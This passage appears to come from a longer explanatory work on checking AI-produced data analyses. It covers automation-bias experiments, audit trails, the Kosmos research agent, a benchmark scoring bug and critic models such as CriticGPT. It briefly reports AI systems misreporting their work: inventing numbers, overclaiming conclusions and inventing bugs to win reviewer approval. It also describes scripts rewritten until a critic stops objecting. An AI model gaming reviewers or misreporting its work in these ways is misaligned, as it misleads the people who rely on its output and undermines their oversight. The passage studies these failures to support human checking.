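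A model reading a figure might write that the top of a bar lies just below the 0.10 gridline, so the value is about 0.098. This sounds careful, but the model could write the same sentence after measuring the wrong bar. If the model marked the spot it measured on the figure, the researcher could see at once which bar it was.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. On easy mazes, the path made little difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the path, because following it was much less work than solving the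 maze. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If so, some automation bias is a choice, and making checks easier should reduce it. An overlay, for example, makes a bar in a chart easier to check. Helping users check the choice of statistical model is harder, because a paragraph defending a standard error doesn't prove the choice correct in the way that an unobstructed path through a maze proves which exit is right.

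### Committing to an answer first

Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to cut a meal's carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

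Together, these three designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing explanations alone, but they didn't eliminate it. People rated the most effective designs lowest. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least useful to the reviewers who most need them.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. They deferred especially strongly when they saw the model's explanation first, so an explanation meant to help people check an answer can instead increase deference if it is shown too early.

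For 2,000 extracted values, answering first means reading every bar without the model's table, which is doing the extraction by hand. At thirty seconds each, the researcher could read 200 of them in an hour and forty minutes. Saving her readings before she opens the model's table stops her from nudging them towards the model's numbers and lets a script compare the two columns, as in double entry.

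She can use the same method on the statistics with almost no extra effort, by writing down how she would handle values from the same figure before she reads the script. This helps if she knows about clustered data but might otherwise have skimmed past the problem. If she doesn't know about it, her plan will contain the same error.

### Confidence scores and warning lights

A reviewer can use confidence scores to decide where to look. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) tested such scores on a task in which people predicted others' incomes with a model's help. The scores led people to trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you can't produce a better one. The researcher has an advantage here because she can go back and measure a doubtful bar.

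A newer trial had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembled that of the earlier trial, but both groups received the flawed advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three models of different families.

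The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14.0-point drop that wrong advice caused among physicians in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also gave them other models' opinions of the advice, so it did more than direct their attention.

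Warning lights can save the researcher a lot of time if they mark the right values. Suppose they mark 400 of her 2,000 values as doubtful, and those 400 contain 150 of the 250 errors. At thirty seconds each, she can check them in three hours and twenty minutes. But the other 100 errors have a green light, which gives her a reason not to check them. The rating models might make some of these errors too, such as reading the bar of 4.99 as 4.

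## Analyses delivered as code that can be inspected and rerun

A model asked to pool the researcher's 2,000 values could reply only that the treatment raises the outcome by 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.35 (the numbers are invented). That reply gives her nothing to check. If she instead requires the data file and the script that produced the estimate, she can run the script, see whether it prints 0.31, and read the line that computes the standard error. If that line treats values from the same figure as independent, she can change it and rerun the script. With the same clustering as in the earlier example, the standard error more than triples and the interval widens, running from 0.18 to 0.44.

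The script is little help to someone checking the analysis if the data file is just a column of numbers, because she can't tell which bar in a chart the value in row 1,312 came from. She also needs an audit trail that links each reported number to its source and to the steps that produced it. For a value extracted from a chart, the trail includes the paper, figure, panel, bar label, exact model version, prompt and the model's reply.

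The model's reply is worth keeping because a repeated extraction may give a different answer, and the developer may withdraw the model. A script, by contrast, normally prints the same result from the same input. Carstensen tested a preview model that Google then scheduled for shutdown on 25 May 2026, so nobody can repeat that run under the same name. For the ChartX charts, he had kept only the numbers from the models' replies, without the row and column labels, so he could not later calculate a stricter score that checks whether each number has the right label.

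The usual argument for demanding code, that anyone can then verify the analysis, holds only if the code shown is what produced the result, the reader can follow it, and the reader actually does. Any error must also be in the code, rather than in its input data or the question it was written to answer.

Rerunning the script takes almost no skill and tests whether the script produced the reported result. A mismatch is a clear warning that something is wrong. The model may have changed the script after writing its summary, for example, or made the number up. A match is much weaker evidence that the analysis is correct, because a script that averages the wrong column prints the same wrong average every time.

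### How analysts check an AI's analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people at a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis tool. All of them analysed data at work, but 13 were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. For each task, they had the request, the assistant's explanation, its code, and tables of the original, intermediate and final data. Eight of the ten analyses contained errors that the tool had made itself, though Gu and colleagues chose which errors to include. The models behind the tool are now several generations old.

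The participants carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on flawed analyses. In 41 of the 52, they began by reading the explanation or the code to find out what the assistant had done. Once they had noticed an issue but not yet settled it, they often turned to the data, examining mainly the data tables in 17 of 31 such cases.

The analysts needed the data because some errors can't be seen in the code alone. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the assistant selected only the rows whose brand was "Nivea" and missed another brand in the table, "Nivea Men". One analyst noticed it while looking through the table. Someone reading only the code would have had no reason to object, because selecting the "Nivea" rows looks correct.

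Analysts caught other errors using general knowledge. One who was checking a list of the most profitable Bollywood films saw *Jurassic World* on it. The same analysis had a less obvious error. The assistant's explanation mentioned that some of the budget figures were bad, but its code calculated returns from them anyway. A user who read only the explanation could easily have assumed that the assistant had dealt with the problem.

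On a task about incoming flights, the assistant filtered the data in the wrong order and counted bookings instead of flights. Two analysts noticed the wrong order from the explanation, and a third became suspicious because 2,800 flights seemed a lot for one day. A software engineer with 15 years' experience, who could read the code, also doubted the result at first, but decided that it "looked more or less correct" after comparing the explanation and the code with the data.

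Participants didn't always need to know the programming language to check the analysis. The assistant wrote in Python, and one participant who had never used it worked out how to do the task in SQL, a database language, then compared those steps with the assistant's explanation and comments. Others who couldn't follow the code became less sure of their conclusions or relied on the explanation instead.

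Gu and colleagues also had the impression that people noticed errors faster when the assistant stated its assumptions. In a task on hotel rankings, it said it assumed that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, and two analysts caught that this was wrong. An assumption written in a sentence is easier to question than one left implicit in code. But the researchers didn't deliberately vary whether the assistant stated its assumptions, so the tasks where it did may have been easier.

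The study doesn't report what share of the errors the participants caught. The participants also had unusually good conditions for catching them. A tutorial showed them an error by the assistant before they started, and the researchers had prepared tables of the intermediate data, which many tools don't provide. Even so, some participants accepted wrong answers.

### People who cannot read the code

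Many users of these tools can't program, so they inspect an analysis by reading a plain-language explanation of it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well this works with ten people in marketing, sales or business development. Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, wrote and ran code for eight tasks on a TV company's sales data, then explained what it had done. Participants saw the explanations but not the code. Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations wherever they didn't match the code, whereas ordinary users get them uncorrected.

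A note on each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it. Even so, they caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed, though noticing this requires no knowledge of statistics. In another task, the model had to maximize sales by adjusting factors such as advertising. It considered only amounts that the company had spent before, and nobody questioned that. Most participants also did not point out that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, which people in marketing surely know about.

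Technical language may have discouraged readers from using what they knew. The model had compared two forecasting methods and chosen the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. The square root of that is about 11,600, so the forecasts were typically off by roughly that much, in the units used for sales. A manager who knows the company's usual sales can judge whether an error of that size is acceptable, but probably can't interpret a mean squared error of 134 million. A marketing associate who read this analysis found no "obvious deficiencies in this kind of methodology".

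Virk and Liu then tried two remedies with 18 new participants. When they divided the explanations into clearly separate steps, eight of nine people noticed that the model had tested only one price. When they also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine did. But on four of the other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. Each version of a task had only nine readers, so much of this variation could be due to chance.

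A person who can't read code can still ask for it to be run differently. A sales manager could ask for predicted sales at $800, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200, and would see that the original answer covered only one of those prices. Some participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of statistical measures, and these are easy to produce with code. Virk and Liu didn't test whether people who can request reruns find more errors.

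### Reports in which every claim cites its code

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, an AI research system with an unusually complete audit trail. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours, it runs many copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature, and then writes reports on what they found. Every statement in a report cites either a published paper or a notebook containing the code and its output.

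An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, more than most people would read. At the 100 to 200 lines an hour that Aurigemma and Panko consider feasible for an inspector, reading them all would take 210 to 420 hours. The citations help by directing the reader to the relevant notebook. A run includes 166 data analyses on average, so each averages about 250 lines and would take one to three hours to inspect. A report contains three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims that together rest on eight or nine pieces of agent work. If all of these were data analyses, checking one discovery would take between 10 and 23 hours.

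To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to test them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

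| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Eight of the 55 data-analysis statements from Kosmos failed, even though each came with its code. Including the code makes a statement easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Some of the eight failures may reflect a defensible difference between the expert's method and Kosmos's. The test also doesn't measure how many of the errors a reader would have found by inspecting the notebooks, because the experts never opened them.

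The interpretations scored much lower, at 57.9%, but there were only 19 of these statements. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is larger because they came from only three reports. Mitchener and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the score is low because Kosmos tends to treat a statistically significant result as a scientifically valuable one. Evaluators also found that it made excessively strong claims. Even when the code is faultless and the notebook prints a correct p-value, the report can draw a conclusion that the p-value doesn't support.

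Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) re-examined three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology in *When AI Does Science*. One hypothesis was that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell responds through p53, a gene that helps control the reaction to DNA damage. They reconstructed the analysis for the four cell lines with complete data and found a rank correlation of −0.40.

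The correlation of −0.40 was calculated from four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce one this strong three times out of four. Nusrat and Nusrat found nearly the same figure when they replaced the five repair genes with 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% of which gave a correlation at least as strong. Rerunning the calculation would give −0.40 every time, so it would not show that four points are too few to support any conclusion. A reader can see that without opening the notebook if the report includes the number of cell lines.

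The other hypotheses did better. Across 16 breast cancer cell lines, the activity of the gene CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the response to radiation, and only 0.39% of random genes matched that. About a third of random genes did at least as well as OGT, a second gene Kosmos proposed. A score based on 12 genes was more accurate than 98% of random scores at predicting which prostate cancer patients would relapse first, but 37% of random scores had at least as large an effect on risk. Nusrat and Nusrat call that result plausible but uncertain. They offer their own analysis code only on request, so readers can't inspect it as easily as they can a Kosmos report.

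In at least one case, Kosmos miscalculated a value that users could check against a reference. The instructions for a run on solar cells warn that Kosmos had earlier miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's quality, from the raw measurements. The dataset also contained a summary table of precomputed fill factors, and comparing Kosmos's values with the table is much faster than reading its code. The instructions require Kosmos to use the table whenever the two disagree, unless it can identify the cause and justify its own value with a reproducible calculation.

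### The PlotPick correction

Carstensen's comparison of vision-language models with DePlot is largely an AI-generated analysis. Carstensen chose the question, the test charts and the measures, directed the work and takes responsibility for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted most of the text and wrote or revised most of the code that scored the models. The first version of the paper contained false conclusions because of a mistake in that code.

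The mistake was in how the script read the correct answers for PlotQA, one of the two chart collections. Suppose a horizontal bar chart has five bars labelled 2004 to 2008, with lengths of 12, 15, 11, 18 and 20. PlotQA stores the labels in one field and the lengths in another. The script read the same field for every chart. That field contains the plotted values for the line charts in the test, but it contains the labels for horizontal bar charts, so the script would record the correct answers for this chart as 2004, 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2008.

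This happened on 427 of the 529 charts. A model could misread every bar on these charts and still score well by copying the years. With a 5% tolerance, even wrong years would pass, because 5% of 2004 is about 100.

The same mistake also determined which charts were in the test. Carstensen had started with 1,000, of which 898 were horizontal bar charts. The script skipped 471 charts because the field contained words, such as country names, but kept charts where it contained years. So the script never crashed, and its output looked like a normal set of scores.

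Those scores ranged from 86% to 99%, and the first version claimed that all six reported models had outperformed DePlot on both collections. It took DePlot's PlotQA score, 94.2%, from a published result that used a different measure and the full set of test charts. Carstensen had run DePlot on the same 529 charts but had not reported the result. When he scored everything against the plotted values, DePlot outperformed four of the six models.

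A careful reader could have rejected part of the claim without any code. The weakest model scored 86.3%, below DePlot's 94.2%, so even by the paper's own numbers, not all the models had beaten DePlot. The main error was harder to find from outside because, contrary to the paper's first version, the benchmark scripts and results were not in the application's public repository.

Access to the script might not have been enough either. The line that read the field was correct for 102 of the charts, and only a reader who knew how PlotQA stores horizontal bars would have seen that it was wrong for the rest. Comparing the supposed answers with the charts would have been quicker. The error affected 81% of the charts, so a person who opened three at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one affected chart, and the error would have been easy to spot because the answers listed years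 instead of bar lengths. Nobody seems to have made that comparison before the first version appeared.

Claude models that had both the paper and the code found the errors over several rounds of review. Having both probably mattered, because many of the errors were mismatches between them. According to the text, for example, every experiment used the same simple prompt, but two Claude models had received a longer one for the results shown in the figures. A score of 70.5% for DePlot came from 60 charts used during development, but it appeared next to the other models' results on 300 different charts, in a column for a different measure. The calculation in the code was valid and the table in the paper looked plausible, so a reviewer with only one of them would have seen nothing wrong.

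The first version also reported that a more detailed prompt raised PlotQA scores by one to three points. When rescored correctly, the two models tested with both prompts did slightly worse with the detailed one, by 0.5 and 0.4 points, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Carstensen withdrew another claim, that enlarging the images improved accuracy by about three points, because no measurement behind it had survived. That claim may be true, but nobody can verify it without an audit trail.

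The case shows that models given a paper and its code can find serious errors that had reached publication, but not how efficient or thorough such reviews are. Carstensen doesn't say how many problems the reviewers reported or how many were false alarms, so their flag precision is unknown. If 25 of the problems were real, the reviews saved him a lot of work if they raised 30 in total, but he may have spent days dismissing the rest if they raised 500. Their detection rate, the share of the actual errors they found, is also unknown.

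The case also has no comparison with a human reviewer who had the same files, or with a model that had only the paper. Claude models both wrote and reviewed the code, so they may miss the same errors. The case is also public because the reviews found errors. If similar reviews of other projects missed every error, there would be no correction to publish.

The current version is much easier to check. Carstensen has released the scripts and the results for each chart, which anyone can use to regenerate the main tables, the figures and the confidence intervals without paying for model calls. He checked the corrected scoring against PlotQA's stored answers and the models' replies, but not against the chart images. If some of the stored answers are wrong, rerunning the code will reproduce the error.

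### Correct code for the wrong question

Carstensen also describes a test whose results would mislead even if its code contained no mistakes. He paired figures from biomedical papers with tables from the same papers, gave two Claude models an empty copy of each table, and asked them to fill in the numbers that the figure printed as text. On average, they recovered 12.9% and 13.6% of the tables' numbers. These percentages mostly measure how much of a table its figure prints, because half of the tables had 71 or more numbers, far more than a figure shows, and the task excluded reading values from the axes. A reader could mistake the low percentages for evidence that the models are terrible at reading biomedical figures, though Carstensen draws no conclusion from them.

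Gu and colleagues give a simpler example. A company wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and then returned. An analyst asks an AI assistant how many "items" purchased in November were returned. The assistant selects the November orders, keeps the returned ones and adds up the quantities, which gives 5. The answer the company needs is 2, because the five units belong to two products.

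Rerunning the code gives 5 again. Reading it line by line reveals no bug, because each step is right for one meaning of "items". Only someone who compares the code with what the company wanted to know can see the mistake. The participants who checked this task had a written description of that goal. One of them, with ten years' experience, reviewed the original data, used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and accepted the answer because it matched.

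## One model reviewing another's work

Someone who can't judge an analysis can ask a second model what is wrong with it. A model that reviews output, whether another model's or its own, is called a critic model, or critic. A critic will read all 400 lines of a script, which few people do, and in the most recent tests critics found far more errors than human reviewers had. But those tests are less conclusive than they appear from their scores, and critics also report faults that don't exist.

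### What a critic receives and returns

A critic takes a task and somebody's attempt at it, and usually returns a list of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the attempt. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to review ChatGPT's code. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. For example, the function would accept a file in "/safedir_old". The user can check this comment by trying such a path.

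The errors a critic can find depend on what the user gives it. With only the written summary, it can detect a confidence interval that doesn't match the standard error beside it. It needs the script to see that the code treats clustered values as independent, and the figures to see that a table has swapped the treated and control groups. It needs a description of the user's question to see that the script answers the wrong one.

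How well a model finds errors also depends on the wording of the request. In 2023, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah tested GPT-4 on 13 short papers with planted errors. It did poorly when they asked it to review a paper and better when they asked it to look for errors.

### Why catching more errors brings more false alarms

Wrong values tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but many correct values also look odd. A critic told to report anything doubtful will therefore catch more errors than one told to report only clear mistakes, but it will also flag more correct values. The table illustrates this with invented flag counts for the researcher's 2,000 values, assuming 250 are wrong and each flag takes thirty seconds to check.

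| Instruction to the critic | Flags | Real errors among them | Detection rate | Flag precision | Time to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only clear errors | 120 | 100 | 40% | 83% | 1 hour |
| Report anything doubtful | 500 | 200 | 80% | 40% | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The looser instruction doubles the number of errors found but raises the number of false alarms from 20 to 300. Correct values outnumber wrong ones by seven to one, so the critic creates a lot of extra work if it flags even a slightly larger share of the correct ones.

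OpenAI made this trade-off adjustable in CriticGPT. For each piece of code, the software sampled 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest score. The score was the predicted human rating of the critique plus a bonus for each passage it highlighted. Suppose a short critique has two highlights and a predicted rating of 1.0, while a long one has five highlights and a predicted rating of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the short critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to cover more of the real problems but were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. Their standard setting produced four highlights on average.

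### OpenAI's critics

The approach goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead readers. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can sometimes distinguish a bad answer from a good one without being able to explain the fault. If a model reports no faults, even a capable one, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer is good.

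OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, planted subtle bugs in it and described each bug as though they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which excluded many easy bugs. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

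Because the bugs were planted, the raters knew one error that each critique should catch. Without that knowledge, a contractor may not notice that a critique has missed something important, or may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true. When contractors rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less, and the critics trained on those ratings were worse. But knowing about the planted bug doesn't help raters judge complaints about other lines. A critic that adds a convincing but false complaint about one of those lines can still get a good rating, for the same reason that training on human approval can reward convincing wrong answers.

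McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They expect some people could beat the models.

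Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on code with natural ones. The natural bugs came from answers in which a person had already pointed out a clear problem, so the test did not include natural bugs that people miss. CriticGPT's advantage on those could be larger or smaller, so the gap is not clear evidence that planted bugs make critics look better than they are. OpenAI reports that CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", which is some evidence that it finds errors people miss, but most of that data was not code.

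In another part of the study, contractors wrote their reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. Compared with the critic alone, they caught about as many bugs and reported fewer invented ones. If the researcher uses a critic this way, she should expect to remove many of its false alarms but not to find many of the errors it missed.

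### Tests on scientific papers in 2025 and 2026

A year later, models did far worse on published research. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted and that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Ten models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error and its location. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched known ones.

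In an average run, then, o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors. It must have raised about 315 flags, or almost four per paper, and 296 of them matched nothing on the list. When o3 was run four times and an error counted as found if any run caught it, the share found roughly doubled, from 18.4% to 37.8%. A reader would also have up to four times as many flags to check.

The scores varied greatly by type of error. With four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs, but none of the duplicated or manipulated figures. GPT-4.1, which was much weaker overall, found 44.4% of the figure errors. Users can't assume that a model good at checking derivations is also good at checking images.

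The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision. SPOT counts a flag as false unless it matches a listed error, and 76 of the 83 papers have only one. If a paper also contains three errors that nobody has reported, a critic that finds all four scores 25%. Son and colleagues consider unlisted errors highly unlikely, based on case studies in which experts examined the models' output. The experts found that the models made many mistakes typical of students, such as overlooking a field's conventions or misunderstanding a calculation whose steps the paper didn't spell out.

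But *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, 2025) suggests that unlisted errors are common, at least in AI research. It describes the GPT-5 checker that found rising error counts in NeurIPS papers. Experts examined 316 of the checker's flags and confirmed 263, a flag precision of 83.2%. Many of these errors were probably too small for anyone to publish a correction, and papers in other fields may contain fewer of them. Still, if the SPOT papers have even a few each, some of o3's 296 "false" flags pointed to real errors.

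Bianchi also reports that the checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. If that rate applies to the confirmed mistakes, about 63 of every 100 flags would mark a real error and include a correct fix. At that rate, more than a third of the checker's changes would be useless or harmful if a user let it edit the work unsupervised.

Other tests from the period measured narrower skills. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on preprints that their authors had withdrawn, and o3 again did best. They argue that models should be used to check quality rather than to write full reviews, which they fear would encourage careless use and deliberate manipulation. FLAWS, a benchmark from November 2025, used models to plant errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Each critic ranked the passages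 it judged most likely to contain the error, and GPT-5, the best of five, included the planted error in its top ten 39.1% of the time. PaperAudit-Bench (January 2026) includes errors that a critic can detect only by comparing sections of a paper.

The highest scores come from *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 preprint led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. His team gave 15 models the three manuscripts with planted errors from the 2008 *BMJ* study. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%. Open-weight models found between 66% and 89%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review, while the human reviewers had spent almost two hours.

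A model might do well on the 2008 manuscripts because its training data described their errors. Rust's team therefore planted the same 14 types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of these errors, so memorization can't explain much of its score.

| Test | Errors | Best model | Main result |
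|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, May 2025 | Natural, admitted by authors | o3 | Found 21.1%; 6.1% of flags matched the list |
| FLAWS, November 2025 | Planted by models | GPT-5 | Had 39.1% among its top ten suspicions |
| GPT-5 checker, December 2025 | Natural, in AI papers | GPT-5 (only model) | Experts confirmed 83.2% of the flags examined |
| Clinical trials, October 2026 | Planted, 14 types | Claude Opus 5.5 | Found 96% on the 2008 papers |

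### Why 21% and 96% don't measure the same thing

Models improved a great deal between May 2025 and October 2026, but the tests changed too. SPOT covers ten fields and whatever errors the papers' authors made, while Rust's team used one kind of paper and 14 kinds of error. Clinical trials also follow strict rules, and GeekWeek notes that this makes departures easier for software to find. A critic can check a trial report against a standard list of questions, such as whether the randomisation was sound and whether the conclusions follow from the results. The mistake in the PlotPick benchmark was a script that read bar lengths from the wrong field of a PlotQA file, and no standard list would have included a check for that.

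Running Opus 5.5 on SPOT would help show whether better results come from better models or from easier errors. The test would still be imperfect, because the papers' corrections and retractions are public and a newer model may have seen them in training.

The human score of 27% may be too low, because the *BMJ* reviewers could stop at the first fatal flaw. Shah, who had tested GPT-4 on planted errors in 2023, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one of the nine major errors. The models also had the benefit of reporting standards not yet in general use in 2008.

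These points narrow the gap but probably don't close it. To match Opus 5.5, the reviewers would need to have noticed about three and a half times as many errors as they reported. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that even the weakest of the 15 models found 53% of the errors. In a fairer comparison, people and models would both be asked to list every error, and the people would be paid for their time.

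Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged which errors each review had found, and the reviewer that scored highest was another Anthropic model. The judges weren't told who had written each review and used a fixed answer key, which left little room for favouritism. But they still had to decide whether a vague remark about randomisation counted as finding the planted flaw. If they accepted such remarks more often than the people who scored the reviews in 2008, the gap between models and people is smaller than it appears.

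### False alarms and how common an error is

The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of papers without planted errors. Some of these faults may be real. The fault they reported most often in unaltered papers, including those from leading medical journals, was that the results didn't adequately support the conclusions. Whether that is an error is often a matter of opinion.

GeekWeek doesn't say whether a "case" is a whole paper or one type of error in one paper. If it is a whole paper, a 20% false alarm rate means most sound papers get no false alarms. If it is one type of error, the same rate across 14 types means almost three false alarms per sound paper.

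On the less favourable reading, if 10 of 100 papers have a particular flaw, a critic that finds 96% of real flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound papers will raise 9.6 correct flags and 18 false ones. Only about a third of its flags will be right. If 50 of the 100 papers have the flaw, the same critic will raise 48 correct flags and 10 false ones, and 83% will be right. A test that plants many errors in every paper therefore makes a critic's flags look more reliable than they will be in work where errors are rare.

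### A better review may not find more errors

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI and human reviews of papers without planting errors in them. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes their October 2026 paper. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays people to review drafts, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. GPT-5.5 judged each pair and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who saw ten of the pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

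If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 95%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the editors saw the same ten pairs. Even so, the result is fairly strong evidence that experienced editors like these AI reviews.

The model judge's preference for the AI review in all 134 pairs is less persuasive. If its choices had matched the editors', it would have preferred the human review in about 17 pairs. The result suggests it was responding to something nearly all the AI reviews had in common, which could be quality but could also be length, structure or tone.

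Neither the judge nor the editors counted errors. The AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas, including methods and figures and tables. But a review can deserve a high rating for methods because it suggests a useful extra analysis, even if it misses a wrong denominator. If the judge doesn't check, a review can also get a high rating for describing a fault that isn't there. To learn about error detection from these reviews, someone would have to go back to the 124 papers and check which complaints were right.

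Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls King and Worthington's paper provocative but thinks its evidence doesn't support its headline. He formed this view himself before giving the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, which agreed and added further criticisms. When he used their prompt, the model recommended a major revision. That is awkward for their claim, because the better the AI's reviews are, the more seriously readers should take its objections to the paper. Musgrave's experience also shows how easily an AI critic can make users more confident in what they already believe, although he may well be right.

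King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. An editor would instead receive the paper, an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, and the author's response. An author who can run that prompt can keep revising until the model reports no more faults, even if some remain. The same can happen when a coding agent rewrites a script until a critic approves it. That approval is weaker evidence of the script's quality than approval on a first review would be.

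### Critics that repeat the author's mistakes

A critic may also approve an error because it would have made the same one. A model that mistakenly treats 2,000 values from 100 figures as independent when writing a script will find nothing wrong with that when reviewing the script.

A critic can still be useful when it was trained from the same starting model as the model it reviews. OpenAI trained CriticGPT and ChatGPT this way, and CriticGPT found errors in ChatGPT's answers. Finding faults in a finished program is a different task from writing the program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT specifically for it. McAleese and colleagues roughly extrapolate that a critic without that training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to find as many planted bugs.

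That evidence doesn't answer the objection, because neither test set contained the errors that worry the researcher most, the ones that look right to both her and the model. People planted the bugs in one set, so those weren't the model's own mistakes. The model made the bugs in the other set, but people had already found them.

Asking a model to reconsider its own answers can make them less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Current models may do better, but there is still a risk that, like an overcautious human reviewer, they will change answers that were right.

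If a critic runs a test, it can catch some errors it would otherwise miss. It can execute the script with the values grouped by figure and report that the standard error triples. The user can then look at a result instead of choosing between two models' opinions.

### Who can check the critic

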